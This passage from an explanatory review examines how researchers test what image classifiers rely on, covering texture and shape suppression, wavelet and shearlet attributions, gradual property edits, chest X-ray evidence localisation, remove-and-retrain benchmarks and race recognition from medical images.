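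However, the reversal may not be due to the matching, because the researchers also replaced the bilateral filter with Gaussian blur and patch shuffling with distortion. Blur damages shape more than the bilateral filter does, with scores of 0.66 and 0.80 in the earlier validation, and distortion may do less harm than shuffling. At one pair of settings that Jiang and colleagues did not match, four of the five networks already did worse under blur than under distortion. ResNet50, for example, kept 64% of its accuracy under blur and 72% under distortion. Testing the bilateral filter and patch shuffling at matched strengths would show how much the matching contributes.

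The index also has weaknesses. The researchers used the same 800 pictures to find the separating combinations and to measure the separation. They took up to 512 measurements per picture, so the combinations may partly fit accidental properties of those pictures, and the index would then count the loss of those properties as damage. The measurements are also based on waves, so a change that alters them greatly may have little effect on a person or a neural network. Jiang and colleagues say that their conclusion depends on the chosen edits, models, pictures and measurements.

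Testing each edit at a single strength is therefore not enough to rank shape and texture. A more reliable experiment would test each edit across its full range of strengths and match the resulting curves in at least two ways, such as by human accuracy and by category separation. If the ranking depends on the matching method, the experiment hasn't settled whether shape or texture matters more.

### Why preference and reliance can differ

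Suppression and cue conflict could give different answers even with perfectly matched edits. Cue conflict measures which cue decides the prediction when the two disagree, while suppression measures how much accuracy the model loses when one cue is weakened and nothing contradicts the other.

Suppose a classifier uses texture whenever it recognises one and otherwise uses shape. In this invented example, every object has a recognisable shape, but only 40% of ordinary photographs contain a recognisable texture.

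| Test | Result |
|---|---|
| Cue conflict with clear textures | Follows texture every time |
| Complete suppression of texture | Keeps 100% of its accuracy |
| Complete suppression of shape | Keeps 40% of its accuracy |

On cue-conflict images, the classifier always predicts the class of the texture, yet on photographs it loses accuracy only when shape is missing. Both results are correct, and they differ because the researchers chose a recognisable texture for every cue-conflict image, while many photographs have no recognisable texture. When a photograph has both cues, either can replace the other, like the two wheels in the bicycle example.

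Geirhos and colleagues showed that networks often classify an image by its texture when texture and shape conflict, at least in stylised images. That doesn't establish how much a network needs texture to classify an ordinary photograph. Conversely, even if a network's accuracy drops only slightly when texture is suppressed, a misleading texture could still change its prediction.

In some newer models, the preference for texture or shape can change without retraining. In *Can We Talk Models Into Seeing the World Differently?*, Gavrikov, Lukasik and colleagues (2024) studied models that answer written questions about pictures. They found that these models do not simply inherit their texture or shape bias from the part that processes the image, and that rewording the prompt can shift the bias in some of them. Cue-conflict results for such models should therefore include the prompt.

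### Scrambling parts inside the network

Patch shuffling both rearranges the parts of an object and cuts through them. In *A novel feature-scrambling approach reveals the capacity of convolutional neural networks*, Farahat, Effenberger and Vinck (2023) separate these effects by scrambling a network's internal features instead of its pixels.

They first trained a base network in which each final unit receives information from only a limited area, such as 23 by 23 pixels. They then froze this network and fed its features into a second network that covers the whole picture. Because the features describe intact parts of the object, scrambling their positions between the two networks changes the arrangement without creating false edges or cutting up the parts.

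In some experiments, the researchers trained the second network on scrambled features and compared its accuracy with that of a network trained on features in their correct places. If the correct arrangement gives higher accuracy, the network has learned something useful from it. In other experiments, they trained the second network normally and scrambled the features only during testing, which measures how much the trained network relies on the arrangement. Because the network wasn't trained on scrambled features, this second test can still produce off-distribution inputs, though they occur deeper inside the model.

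A larger network might do better simply because it has more layers. To control for this, the researchers added a second network of the same depth that processes each position separately, so it can't learn how neighbouring parts fit together.

Farahat and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks can use fairly long-range relations between parts, up to an intermediate scale, but not the complete global shape. How much they use these relations depends on the data. Adding the second network helped a lot when the base network covered only small areas and the task was to recognise sketches, which have no surface texture. It helped less with photographs of animals and with ImageNet. Even within ImageNet, the networks used different strategies for different classes, so a single label of "texture-biased" or "shape-biased" is too simple. Because the experiments used purpose-built networks, they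 are better evidence of what such networks can learn than of what any existing classifier does.

### Photographs, medical images and satellite images

Burgert and colleagues also compared ResNet50 networks trained for different kinds of pictures. They used five collections each of ordinary photographs, medical images and high-resolution pictures taken from above, such as satellite images. The collections have different numbers of classes, so the researchers rescaled accuracy to put chance at 0 and the original accuracy at 1:

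$$\text{relative accuracy} = \frac{A_{\text{suppressed}} - A_{\text{chance}}}{A_{\text{original}} - A_{\text{chance}}}$$

The networks for ordinary photographs lost the most accuracy from patch shuffling and little from texture suppression or greyscale. Those for satellite images were less sensitive to shuffling but lost much more from texture suppression in all five collections. This makes sense because many satellite image classes, such as fields and residential areas, consist of repeating patterns without a distinctive outline. The satellite networks also lost accuracy in greyscale, probably because colour helps identify types of land.

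Results varied more on medical images. Removing colour sharply reduced accuracy in most of the collections, but not for chest X-rays, which are already grey. Suppressing texture reduced accuracy moderately on pictures of tissue and blood cells, and little on pictures of skin and retinas. Some of these results may be imprecise. The network for retinas was correct on only 57.5% of pictures before any edit, so the gap between chance and original accuracy was narrow, and a small change in accuracy changed the rescaled value a lot.

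Unequal edits are a less serious problem here than in the comparison of shape with texture, because the researchers applied the same edit to all three kinds of picture. But one filter can still remove more useful information from a picture of farmland than from a picture of a dog. Some of a network's reliance on shape, texture or colour also came from what it had learned before it saw the satellite images. When Burgert and colleagues started from a network already trained on ImageNet and then trained it on the same satellite images, the losses from suppressing texture or colour shrank by up to 20%, while the losses from suppressing shape grew by up to 7%.

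## What pixel maps cannot tell apart

Greyscale conversion and texture filters change one kind of pattern wherever it occurs in a picture, whereas a pixel map divides the credit for a prediction among parts of the picture. The map doesn't show which pattern the classifier responds to in each part, because several patterns usually share the same pixels, as the colour, texture and outline of the black sheep did in the earlier example. The same map can therefore fit several reasons for a prediction.

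### Two models with the same map

The half-striped row of pixels from the discussion of Fourier edits, 5, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, is enough to show the problem. Suppose model A measures the brightness of the left half and model B measures its stripes:

$$s_A = x_1 + x_2 + x_3 + x_4 = 16, \qquad s_B = x_1 - x_2 + x_3 - x_4 = 4$$

Many gradient maps show the absolute value of each derivative. For both models, these values are 1, 1, 1, 1, 0, 0, 0, 0. Painting the left half black takes both scores to zero, and painting the right half black changes neither. Gradient maps and maps made by hiding regions both correctly mark the left half, but neither shows that the models measure different things.

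Replacing the stripes with their average, which gives 4, 4, 4, 4, does separate the models. Model A still scores 16, while model B falls to 0.

The signs of the derivatives would also have distinguished the two models, because model B's signs alternate. The signed gradient fully describes a linear model, but for a deep network it describes only the effect of tiny changes, and a person can't easily read a pattern from thousands of alternating signs. A map still narrows down the possible reasons for a prediction. If it gives the sky no importance, the sky's colour is an unlikely reason, unless another region can substitute for the sky.

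### Size, shape and position in dSprites

De Mijolla and colleagues tested whether Shapley values for named properties can separate patterns that share pixels. They used dSprites, a collection of computer-generated pictures of single white figures on black. The figures vary in shape, size, orientation, and horizontal and vertical position. The researchers explained a rule they had written themselves instead of a trained network, so they knew the right answer. The rule counts the white pixels in the top half of the picture and assigns one of six classes, which correspond to the six sizes of figure.

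They edited one property at a time with a generative network that had learned to describe the pictures without labels. They rotated its internal code so that two entries matched horizontal and vertical position. On average across the collection, vertical position and size received most of the credit. Shape, orientation and horizontal position received little, as the rule implies.

They also explained a picture with a large figure entirely in the lower half, which the rule puts in class 0. Vertical position received most of the credit. Size received a negative value, because a large figure usually produces a higher count.

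A pixel map made by hiding regions with black would be blank for this picture, because the top half is already black and the rule doesn't use the lower half. A white fill would work better, since it would change the count wherever it covered part of the top half. That map would show which part of the picture the rule uses, but it still couldn't distinguish the effect of the figure's size from that of its shape.

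This test is fair because the researchers knew the rule, but it is also easy. Photographs vary in far more than five ways, and no one can check a learned encoding against a complete list of those ways.

### Handwritten digits and faces

The same researchers ran a harder test on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, with a rule that checks whether the digit encloses a hole. The digit's value mattered most, since 0, 6, 8 and 9 nearly always have a hole and 1, 3, 5 and 7 almost never do. Writing style and stroke thickness also mattered, because people write 4 both open and closed, and a thick stroke can fill a hole.

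These values are less reliable than those for dSprites because the encoding was entangled, meaning that one entry changed several properties. As well as the mixing of stroke thickness and hole size mentioned earlier, the entry for writing style turned some 7s into 9s. Only the 9 has a hole, so some of the credit for "writing style" may belong to the digit's value. De Mijolla and colleagues expect this error to be small. Its size would be hard to determine with a trained network instead of a known rule.

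They then explained a real classifier, which predicted whether a celebrity's photograph carried the label "attractive" in the CelebA collection and was right on 78.7% of new photographs. Pixel maps from several methods differed for one of its predictions, and none showed whether the person's age or gender had affected it. They used an image-editing network that could change labelled attributes to estimate the Shapley values of those attributes.

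Gender had the largest influence on the classifier's predictions overall, followed by attributes such as age, glasses and blond hair. Women in the collection were more than twice as likely as men to be labeled attractive. For one young man whom the classifier rated unattractive, his gender supported the prediction and his youth counted against it.

Editing this man's age barely changed his appearance but clearly changed the classifier's output. The researchers varied age step by step, saw the output change with it, and concluded that the classifier uses age. However, their check used the same editing network as the explanation, so it confirms that the classifier responds to the edit but doesn't show that the edit changes only age. If the network had learned that older people in the collection wear different make-up, for example, its "age" edit might change the make-up too.

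The list of attributes was also incomplete, so the researchers grouped everything else that distinguishes one photograph from another into a single "unlabelled" pattern. For another man, whom the classifier rated attractive, this pattern received much of the credit. Its Shapley value explains little because it doesn't show which of the grouped differences affected the rating.

### Wavelets keep place and scale together

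Named attributes require a learned editor, but wavelets can separate some overlapping patterns with a fixed formula. A wavelet is a ripple that averages to zero and covers a limited area. By stretching and moving it, a program can measure how much detail of each size there is at each place. The Fourier transform, by contrast, measures detail of each size over the whole picture.

The simplest example is the Haar wavelet, which compares neighbouring pixels. For each pair $(a, b)$, the program computes a detail and a scaled sum:

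$$d = \frac{a-b}{\sqrt{2}}, \qquad s = \frac{a+b}{\sqrt{2}}$$

In the row 5, 3, 5, 3, 4, 4, 4, 4, the four details are 1.41, 1.41, 0 and 0. Setting the first two to zero and reversing the calculation removes the stripes on the left and leaves the right half unchanged, giving a uniform row of 4s. Deleting the row's main Fourier wave had left the original stripes at half strength and added new ones on the right.

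The program measures coarser detail by repeating the calculation on the sums, then on the sums of those sums, doubling the scale each time. In an image, it also separates horizontal, vertical and diagonal detail.

Wavelets show where a pattern is, but they measure its size less exactly. Each scale covers an octave of frequencies, so a weave with threads 10 pixels apart may look the same as one with threads 12 pixels apart. The scale at which a pattern appears can also depend on how the pattern lines up with the grid. The row 5, 5, 3, 3, 5, 5, 3, 3 has no Haar detail at the finest scale, only at the next one. Shifted by one pixel, it becomes 3, 5, 5, 3, 3, 5, 5, 3, and all the detail moves to the finest scale. Smoother wavelets reduce this effect but don't remove it.

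### Gradients for wavelets

Kasmi, Brunetto and colleagues (2024), in *One Wave To Explain Them All*, turn wavelets into an explanation called the Wavelet Attribution Method (WAM). Let $z$ be the list of wavelet coefficients and $\mathcal{W}^{-1}$ the calculation that restores the picture. The simplest version scores each coefficient by how fast the class score changes with it:

$$\gamma(z) = \left|\frac{\partial f_y(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z))}{\partial z}\right|$$

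With Haar wavelets, this distinguishes the two models above. Model A's scores lie entirely at coarse scales and model B's entirely at the finest one, while both maps still highlight the left half of the row.

For wavelets of this kind, the gradient with respect to the wavelet coefficients is the wavelet transform of the signed pixel gradient, so it contains no new information about the network. Its advantage is that taking absolute values after the transform keeps brightness and stripes distinct, whereas taking absolute values of the pixel gradient makes them look the same.

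A stronger version, WAM-IG, applies integrated gradients to the coefficients, starting from a baseline $z_0$ such as zero:

$$\gamma_{\text{IG}} = (z - z_0)\int_0^1 \frac{\partial f_y\bigl(\mathcal{W}^{-1}(z_0 + \alpha(z-z_0))\bigr)}{\partial z}\,d\alpha$$

Another version, WAM-SG, averages gradients over noisy copies of the picture, as SmoothGrad does for pixels. Kasmi and colleagues compared both versions with four gradient methods on 1,000 ImageNet photographs, using an EfficientNet and the insertion and deletion tests. Grad-CAM, one of the four, makes a coarse map from a late layer's activations.

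| Method | Insertion (higher is better) | Deletion (lower is better) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.140 | 0.008 |
| SmoothGrad | 0.129 | 0.119 | 0.010 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.113 | 0.113 | 0.000 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.364 | 0.303 | 0.061 |
| WAM-SG | 0.419 | 0.097 | 0.322 |
| WAM-IG | 0.447 | 0.049 | 0.398 |

The last column is the difference between the other two. Kasmi and colleagues define their "faithfulness" score the same way, but the scores they print for the two wavelet methods, 0.350 and 0.370, don't match this difference. The ranking is the same either way.

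If the test removes wavelet coefficients instead of pixels, that choice may explain part of WAM's lead. The comparison of Fourier coefficients with pixels had the same problem, and a ranking by energy alone would again be a useful control.

Adding up the scores at each scale gives a quick summary of a network's behaviour. Across 1,000 photographs, an ordinary ResNet relied more on fine scales than three adversarially trained ones did, which agrees with the Fourier results. In a photograph of an elephant, the trunk and ears were important at fine, intermediate and coarse scales. Kasmi and colleagues interpret this as showing that the network needs texture, contours and broad edges together. The scores suggest this, but confirming it would require removing each kind of detail and running the network again.

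*Assessment of the Reliablity of a Model's Decision by Generalizing Attribution* (2023) masks parts of a picture's wavelet transform, converts the result back into an image and passes it to the model. This requires running the model many times per picture, while WAM's simplest version needs one backward pass.

### Masks made of edges

A related kind of explanation is the smallest part of a picture that is enough to keep the prediction. To find it, an optimiser adjusts a mask that keeps some pixels and removes others. If the optimiser can set every pixel of the mask freely, the mask itself may add shapes to the picture. In one example, the mask for a photograph of a barn contained the outline of a barn that wasn't in the photograph. The usual remedy is to force the mask to be smooth, but a smooth mask can't separate a harp's strings from the child behind them.

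In 2023, Kolek, Windesheim and colleagues proposed a different remedy, ShearletX, in *Explaining Image Classifiers with Multiscale Directional Image Representation*. ShearletX masks shearlet coefficients instead of pixels. A shearlet resembles a wavelet but is long and thin, and it can be tilted by shearing, which slants it like italic type. At scale $a$ it is about $a$ wide and $\sqrt{a}$ long. It is therefore about four times as long as wide at $a = 1/16$ and eight times at $a = 1/64$, so a few shearlets can cover a long edge that would take many wavelets.

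With $T$ for the shearlet transform, ShearletX looks for the mask $m$ that maximises

$$\mathbb{E}_u\Bigl[f_y\bigl(T^{-1}(m \odot T(x) + (1-m)\odot u)\bigr)\Bigr] - \lambda_1 \lVert m\rVert_1 - \lambda_2 \lVert T^{-1}(m\odot T(x))\rVert_1$$

The first term rewards a high class score when random noise $u$ replaces the removed coefficients. The second penalises keeping many coefficients. The third removes faint blurred areas by penalising masks that leave much of the picture visible. Kolek and colleagues avoid inpainting because an inpainter could restore the evidence that the mask removed.

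They prove that masking shearlets can't create new edges in an idealised picture with unlimited resolution. Real pictures have a limited number of pixels, so they also measure the edges that an explanation invents. Their hallucination score is

$$\text{HS} = \frac{\text{edge pixels in the explanation but not in the image}}{\text{edge pixels in the image}}$$

If an image has 2,000 edge pixels and the explanation adds 100 new ones, the score is 0.05. A second score divides the share of the class probability the explanation keeps by the share of the image's information it keeps.

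The researchers compared four kinds of mask on 500 ImageNet photographs with a ResNet18. Unconstrained pixel masks created many edges that were not in the photographs, while smooth pixel masks created almost none. ShearletX and its wavelet version created slightly more than the smooth masks, but scores around 0.01 correspond to very few visible new edges. ShearletX also had a better ratio of probability to information than the smooth masks or the wavelet version, under all three measures of information, but took about five times as long to run as either.

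The ratio is an imperfect measure. An explanation that keeps 95% of the probability with 10% of the information scores 9.5, while one that keeps only 50% of the probability with 5% of the information scores 10. ShearletX also has an advantage on this test because it optimises for much the same combination of high probability and little content.

The hallucination score counts new edges, so it also misses objects that a mask creates by keeping only some of the real edges. Kolek and colleagues show a photograph of hangers that a network misclassified as a crab. ShearletX's explanation consists of edges that look like a crab, and they conclude that it reveals the crab-like pattern the network detected. Those edges are sufficient for the prediction "crab", but only a deletion test could show whether the network needed them in the full photograph.

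Their harp example supports its conclusion better. The network still recognised the harp after ShearletX removed the child playing it, so it didn't need the child. Smooth masks couldn't test this because they kept or removed the child and harp together.

ShearletX applies the same mask to red, green and blue, so it can't remove the colour of a detail while keeping its brightness. This matters in medicine, where colour can be part of the diagnosis. *Spectral Occlusion* (Schmeisser, Lucieri and colleagues, 2025) addresses colours and textures in images of skin lesions, which often overlap and spread over a large area. The method uses "spectral manipulation" to show which of them affect a prediction, alongside an ordinary map of regions. It is unclear from the abstract whether "spectral" refers to spatial frequencies or to colours. The difference is important because weakening a band of spatial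 frequencies can remove a lesion's fine texture without changing its overall hue. The paper reports an average gain of 0.38 in "Sensitivity" over established methods. Researchers use that name for more than one test of explanations, so the figure alone doesn't show that the method separates colour from texture.

### Changing one property by degrees

Penzel and Denzler, in *Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, published in 2026, change a named property of one picture in small steps and record the output at each step. For most experiments they use a diffusion model that edits pictures according to written instructions, such as a request for darker fur. At each stage of its work, the editor estimates the noise in the picture twice, with the instruction $c$ and without it, and exaggerates the difference:

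$$\tilde{e} = e(z, \varnothing) + s\,\bigl[e(z, c) - e(z, \varnothing)\bigr]$$

A larger $s$ makes the edit stronger. As the researchers raised $s$ from 1 to 15, a dog's light fur gradually darkened in the resulting pictures.

Their score is the average size of the slope along the series. If $X$ is the property and $I_x$ the picture in which it has value $x$, then

$$\mathbb{E}\bigl[|\nabla_X f|\bigr] \approx \frac{1}{|\mathcal{X}|}\sum_{x \in \mathcal{X}} |\nabla_x f(I_x)|$$

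A score of 0.01 means that the output moves by about one percentage point per step. The intermediate steps matter because an effect can reverse. For example, an age classifier's score for "young" might fall from 0.9 to 0.3 as a young person's hair turns from brown to grey, then return to 0.9 as it turns white, since some young people dye their hair white. Comparing only the first and last pictures would suggest that hair colour had no effect.

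Random jitter can also raise the score, so the researchers shuffle the outputs 10,000 times and compare the original score with the shuffled ones. This tests whether the output changes systematically with the property, not whether the effect is large. In one example, changing the background brightness had a statistically significant effect on all three networks tested, although the largest average change was 0.06 percentage points per step.

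Those three networks were trained to tell cats from dogs, one on ordinary pictures, one on dark cats and light dogs, and one on light cats and dark dogs. When the editor darkened a light-furred dog, the two biased networks' predictions changed with the fur color, while the ordinary network kept predicting "dog". The scores hardly differed, at 0.0109 and 0.0110 for the biased networks and 0.0099 for the ordinary one, so the full curve was more informative than the score for this picture. When the researchers lightened all the dark cats in the test set, the average scores differed more clearly, at 0.0047 and 0.0031 for the biased networks and 0.0015 for the ordinary one.

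Penzel and Denzler's second test used skin pictures with a known shortcut. In one collection, coloured patches appear beside harmless moles, so a classifier may learn to treat a patch as a sign of healthy skin. They blended such patches into pictures of melanoma, a skin cancer, and increased the opacity step by step. In four architectures, the score was at least eight times as high when the model was trained on biased data as when it was trained on unbiased data. The ResNet18 trained on biased data switched its prediction from "melanoma" to the harmless class as the patch became visible.

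They also tested whether their score or a change in a pixel map better predicts that an edit will change the network's output. For each map method, they measured how much the edit changed the map.

| Network | Accuracy with the gradual-edit score | Accuracy with the best pixel map |
|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs, ordinary | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| Cats and dogs, trained with dark cats | 84.3% | 67.7% |
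| Cats and dogs, trained with dark dogs | 82.2% | 67.1% |
| Skin, ResNet18 | 95.5% | 80.0% |
| Skin, EfficientNet-B0 | 94.3% | 79.0% |
| Skin, ConvNeXt-S | 92.9% | 78.0% |
| Skin, ViT-B/16 | 95.1% | 80.3% |

This comparison favours the new score because the researchers calculate it from the network's outputs during the edit whose effect they want to predict, and those outputs aren't available to the maps. The comparison still shows that a map can change little even when the edited property has changed the prediction.

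Researchers can also change the object physically instead of using a generator to edit the image. To test whether CLIP depends on an object's orientation, Penzel and Denzler photographed a toy elephant, giraffe and stegosaurus on a turntable. CLIP matched the pictures with the correct names best when the animals stood sideways, and worst when they faced towards or away from the camera. Because a turntable changes little besides the view, this experiment avoids doubts about what else an editing model may have altered.

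### What pixel maps do well

Both the CelebA experiment and gradual edits require someone to name a property first. Penzel and Denzler acknowledge this limitation and present their method as a complement to pixel maps. A pixel map needs no list of candidates, so it could draw attention to a coloured patch in the corner of a skin picture that the experimenter had not thought to test.

Pixel maps also work well when the evidence is small and its location is nearly enough to identify it. As a check, de Mijolla and colleagues trained a second classifier on CelebA, which detected slightly open mouths with 91.8% accuracy. For one of its predictions, the pixel maps highlighted the area around the mouth, and the attribute "mouth slightly open" received most of the credit in the Shapley values. The map alone was enough to understand the prediction.

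A good way to combine pixel maps and image edits is to use the map first and then edit what it marks. For example, recolouring the black sheep white would directly test whether its colour was the evidence for "cow".

### Planted triggers

This use of pixel maps works only if the maps highlight the right place, which is hard to check when nobody knows what a network relies on. One solution, used by Casper, Li and colleagues in *Red Teaming Deep Neural Networks with Feature Synthesis Tools* (2023), is to train networks to respond to known backdoor triggers. For instance, a smiley face anywhere in a picture made a ResNet50 predict "bullfrog" 95.8% of the time.

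They then applied 16 map methods to 100 pictures with such patches and measured how well each map correlated with the patch's true position. For comparison, they used an edge detector, which does not use the network. Most methods barely beat it, if at all. Five, including the plain gradient and LIME, did modestly better on average, but only occlusion, the sliding square, did so consistently in both networks they tested.

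These results are old, and correlation is a strict measure. If a network recognises the smiley by its eyes and mouth, a map that marks only those would score lower for omitting the yellow disc. But a compact patch that reliably changes the prediction should be easy for a map to find.

Casper and colleagues also planted triggers that have no single location. Rendering any picture in the style of elephant skin made the network predict "ice cream" every time. They didn't test pixel maps on these triggers, and it is hard to say what a correct map would look like. The texture covers the whole picture, so the map would have to mark everything. Such a map would not distinguish the texture from colour, brightness or any other pattern that covers the image.

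### Chest X-rays

A newer study tests pixel maps on models that nobody has tampered with. Xiong, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Visual Attribution for Chest X-ray Reasoning in Large Vision Language Models*, asked six small open models questions such as whether an X-ray shows an enlarged heart. They took the X-rays from three collections in which experts had drawn boxes around the findings. A box shows what the expert considers relevant, but the model may use something else, so they checked each case in three steps:

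1. Keep the question only if the model answers it correctly.
2. Use an inpainting model to remove the finding from the box, and keep the question only if the answer changes.
3. Apply two similar edits outside the box, and keep the question only if the answer stays the same both times.

When the models answered directly, 1,880 of about 37,000 combinations of model and question passed. The table shows the results for one collection, ImaGenome. The last column is the second divided by the first.

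| Model | Correct answers | Correct and passed both edits | Share of correct answers that passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | 50.5% | 7.5% | 15% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 41.4% | 3.9% | 9% |
| Gemma3-4B | 84.7% | 3.0% | 4% |
| Gemma3-12B | 76.5% | 6.9% | 9% |
| MedGemma-4B | 57.9% | 19.9% | 34% |
| MedGemma1.5-4B | 66.3% | 16.1% | 24% |

In the other two collections, the share never exceeded 13%. Xiong and colleagues conclude that many correct answers don't depend on the region the expert marked. The two MedGemma models, which have medical training, did best on ImaGenome.

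The low shares have other possible causes, though. Every question is about a finding that the experts had marked as present, so the right answer is always "yes". A model that always said "yes" would answer every question correctly but pass none of the edit tests, which may partly explain Gemma3-4B's results. The inpainter may also have failed to remove some findings. And a model can use the marked region yet keep its answer after the edit because a second sign of the disease is still visible elsewhere.

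For the cases that passed, the researchers tested 11 existing methods for locating the evidence. They compared each method's boxes with the expert's and measured overlap as the area the two sets share divided by the total area they cover together. The results shown are averages over the six models for some of the methods.

| Method | ImaGenome | VinDR-CXR | PadChest-GR |
|---|---|---|---|
| Integrated gradients | 11.7% | 9.4% | 13.1% |
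| RISE | 19.2% | 10.1% | 16.8% |
| Occlusion | 22.2% | 13.6% | 20.6% |
| Grad-CAM | 34.5% | 8.5% | 20.3% |
| Gradient-weighted attention | 39.2% | 7.7% | 22.7% |
| MedFocus | 54.3% | 14.9% | 33.0% |

Gradient-weighted attention overlapped most with the expert's region of the existing methods on two collections, apparently by marking most or all of the image. It covered nearly all of the expert's region every time, but most of the area it marked lay outside that region. Marking so much of the image works badly on the third collection, VinDR-CXR, where occlusion was the best existing method, as it had been with planted triggers.

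The settings probably put some methods at a disadvantage. Occlusion hid one 8-by-8-pixel square at a time, about 0.1% of an X-ray, which may hardly affect the model's answer. RISE scored 784 such squares using only 64 random masks. The rule for turning maps into boxes also mattered. When the researchers tuned it separately for three of the methods, those methods' average overlap rose from 13–20% to about 26%.

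MedFocus, the researchers' own method, outlines 11 parts of the chest, such as the heart and each lung. It blacks out a box around each part or around certain combinations, then selects the part or combination whose removal most reduces the probability of the original answer. Blacking out a box of the same size elsewhere reduced the probability much less, so the effect wasn't just due to adding a black box. MedFocus even located the expert's region better with black boxes than with realistic inpainting, with an average overlap of 37.9% against 32.3%.

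The averages may overstate MedFocus's advantage over pixel maps. Its list of body parts comes from ImaGenome, where it had its largest lead, and it was barely better than occlusion on VinDR-CXR. Regions that match how experts divide up a chest help when the task is to reproduce an expert's box.

Even a perfectly placed box would not show why the model made its prediction. Doctors often diagnose an enlarged heart from the cardiothoracic ratio, the width of the heart relative to the width of the chest. Xiong and colleagues note that their checks may exclude cases that depend on such a ratio, because the evidence isn't confined to the marked region. If one model used the ratio and another responded to the brightness of the heart's shadow, the maps for both models could mark the heart. To tell the models apart, an experimenter would have to widen the heart without brightening it.

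## What the data offer and what the model uses

A pattern can carry information about the label even if a trained model doesn't depend on it. If an experimenter widens the heart in a chest X-ray and a classifier's answer doesn't change, the classifier probably doesn't rely on the heart's width. The width may still be a good sign of disease, and another classifier trained on the same X-rays might use it.

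Editing only the test images addresses the question about the model. To learn about the data, the experimenter edits the training images too and trains a new network on them. Let $A(P,Q)$ be the accuracy of a network trained on version $P$ of the images and tested on version $Q$, where $D$ stands for the original images and $D'$ for the edited ones. The two experiments measure different losses:

$$\underbrace{A(D,D) - A(D,D')}_{\text{edit at test}} \qquad\qquad \underbrace{A(D,D) - A(D',D')}_{\text{edit at training and test}}$$

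In a hypothetical dataset with equal numbers of horse and ship images, colour and outline each identify the class perfectly. In this example, a network trained on the dataset has learned to use only colour.

| Pattern removed | Accuracy, edit at test | Accuracy, edit at training and test |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Colour | 50% | 100% |
| Outline | 100% | 100% |
| Both | 50% | 50% |

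Retraining without colour doesn't reduce accuracy because the new network learns the outline instead. Colour may still be informative, since the unchanged accuracy shows only that something else in the images can replace it. To measure how informative colour is by itself, the experimenter would have to train a network on images that keep only their colour.

### Remove and retrain

In *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*, Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) overwrote a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the mean colour. A ResNet-50 trained on ordinary photographs classified 76.68% of the unedited test pictures correctly, but only 0.5% of the edited ones. New ResNet-50s trained on edited photographs reached 63.53% on the edited test pictures. So lost information accounts for only about a sixth of the original network's drop in accuracy. The rest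 came from showing it images unlike those it was trained on.

The ordinary deletion test for pixel maps has the same problem. The researchers' alternative, ROAR (for "remove and retrain"), has four steps:

1. Compute a pixel map for every training and test image.
2. Overwrite the highest-ranked 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of the pixels in each image with the mean colour.
3. Train a new network from scratch on the edited training images and test it on the edited test images. Do this five times.
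4. Compare the accuracy with that of networks trained after random removal. A good map should cause a larger fall.

On ImageNet and two smaller datasets, one of birds and one of food, plain gradients, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal at every level. Averaging the maps over noisy copies, as SmoothGrad does, didn't help. Squaring the noisy maps before averaging them did far better than random removal, and so did taking their variance.

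These rankings depend on more than how well a map locates the evidence. If a map selects scattered pixels, the new network can often infer the missing ones from their neighbours. The overwritten pixels may also trace the object's outline and so reveal what was there, which random removal wouldn't do. The two successful variants tended to remove whole objects, and a solid gap is harder to fill in. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (2023) reports a persistent "blurriness bias" in ROAR scores, so a smoother map may score well without being more faithful to the network.

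### A retrained network is another network

A more basic objection is that ROAR never tests the network whose maps it evaluates. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge this but argue that if accuracy falls after retraining, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network. This inference is reasonable, because if new networks of the same design can't reach the original accuracy without certain pixels, the original network must have used information from them. The argument assumes that training works as well on the edited images as on the originals.

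Even if accuracy stays high after retraining, the original network may depend entirely on the removed pattern, as the horse and ship network depends on colour.

Hooker and colleagues illustrate the difference with artificial data in which four of 16 features carry information about the label. They removed features following the worst possible ranking, which put the uninformative ones first. A linear model fitted to all 16 features lost accuracy quickly, while retrained models lost none until all 12 uninformative features were gone. They conclude that testing without retraining had made a useless ranking look good.

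But the fitted model really did depend on those features. All 16 contain the same strong disturbance, and the model uses the uninformative ones to subtract it from the others. A version with three features makes this easy to check. Let $s$ be the label, 1 or −1, and let $n$ be a disturbance that averages zero:

$$x_1 = s + n, \qquad x_2 = 2s + n, \qquad x_3 = n$$

The linear formula with the smallest coefficients that recovers the label is $(x_2 - x_3)/2 = s$. A model that uses this formula needs $x_3$, even though $x_3$ by itself carries no information about the label. Replacing $x_3$ with its average, zero, changes the output to $s + n/2$, which often has the wrong sign if $n$ is large. A new model fitted without $x_3$ can compute $x_2 - x_1 = s$ and makes no mistakes. Deletion therefore correctly shows that the first model depends on $x_3$, while ROAR correctly shows that the data are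 enough to predict the label without it.

Hooker and colleagues also warn that if a model explicitly selects some inputs and ignores the rest, a retrained version might start to use the ignored inputs. They advise masking those inputs before retraining. They say that deep networks don't have this limitation, but the infrared study below gives some reason to doubt that.

### Recognising race from X-rays

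Retraining is the right way to find out what can be predicted from a collection of images. Gichoya, Banerjee and colleagues (2022), in *AI recognition of patient race in medical imaging*, asked whether networks can recognise patients' self-reported race from medical images, a task radiologists generally believe to be nearly impossible. They measured success by the area under the curve (AUC), the probability that a network gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient from a group than to a randomly chosen patient outside it. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5.

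Networks trained on three large collections of chest X-rays reached AUCs between 0.97 and 0.99 on new patients from the same collection, and between 0.91 and 0.98 on patients from the other two. The researchers then edited the X-rays to look for the pattern responsible. For some edits they trained new networks on the edited X-rays, and for others they tested how a network trained on unedited X-rays performed on the edited ones. The table combines their results with those in *Reading Race*, a preprint by Banerjee, Bhimireddy and colleagues (2021) that gives more detail about separate parts of the X-ray.

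| Edit | New network trained? | What survived |
|---|---|---|
| Low-pass filter | Yes | High AUC until the filter kept only a circle of diameter 10 in the spectrum |
| High-pass filter | Yes | High AUC even after removing a circle of diameter 100 |
| Lower resolution | Yes | AUC above 0.95 from 160 by 160 pixels upwards, and better than chance at 4 by 4 |
| Brightest pixels clipped, to hide bone density | Yes | 0.96 and 0.95 in two collections |
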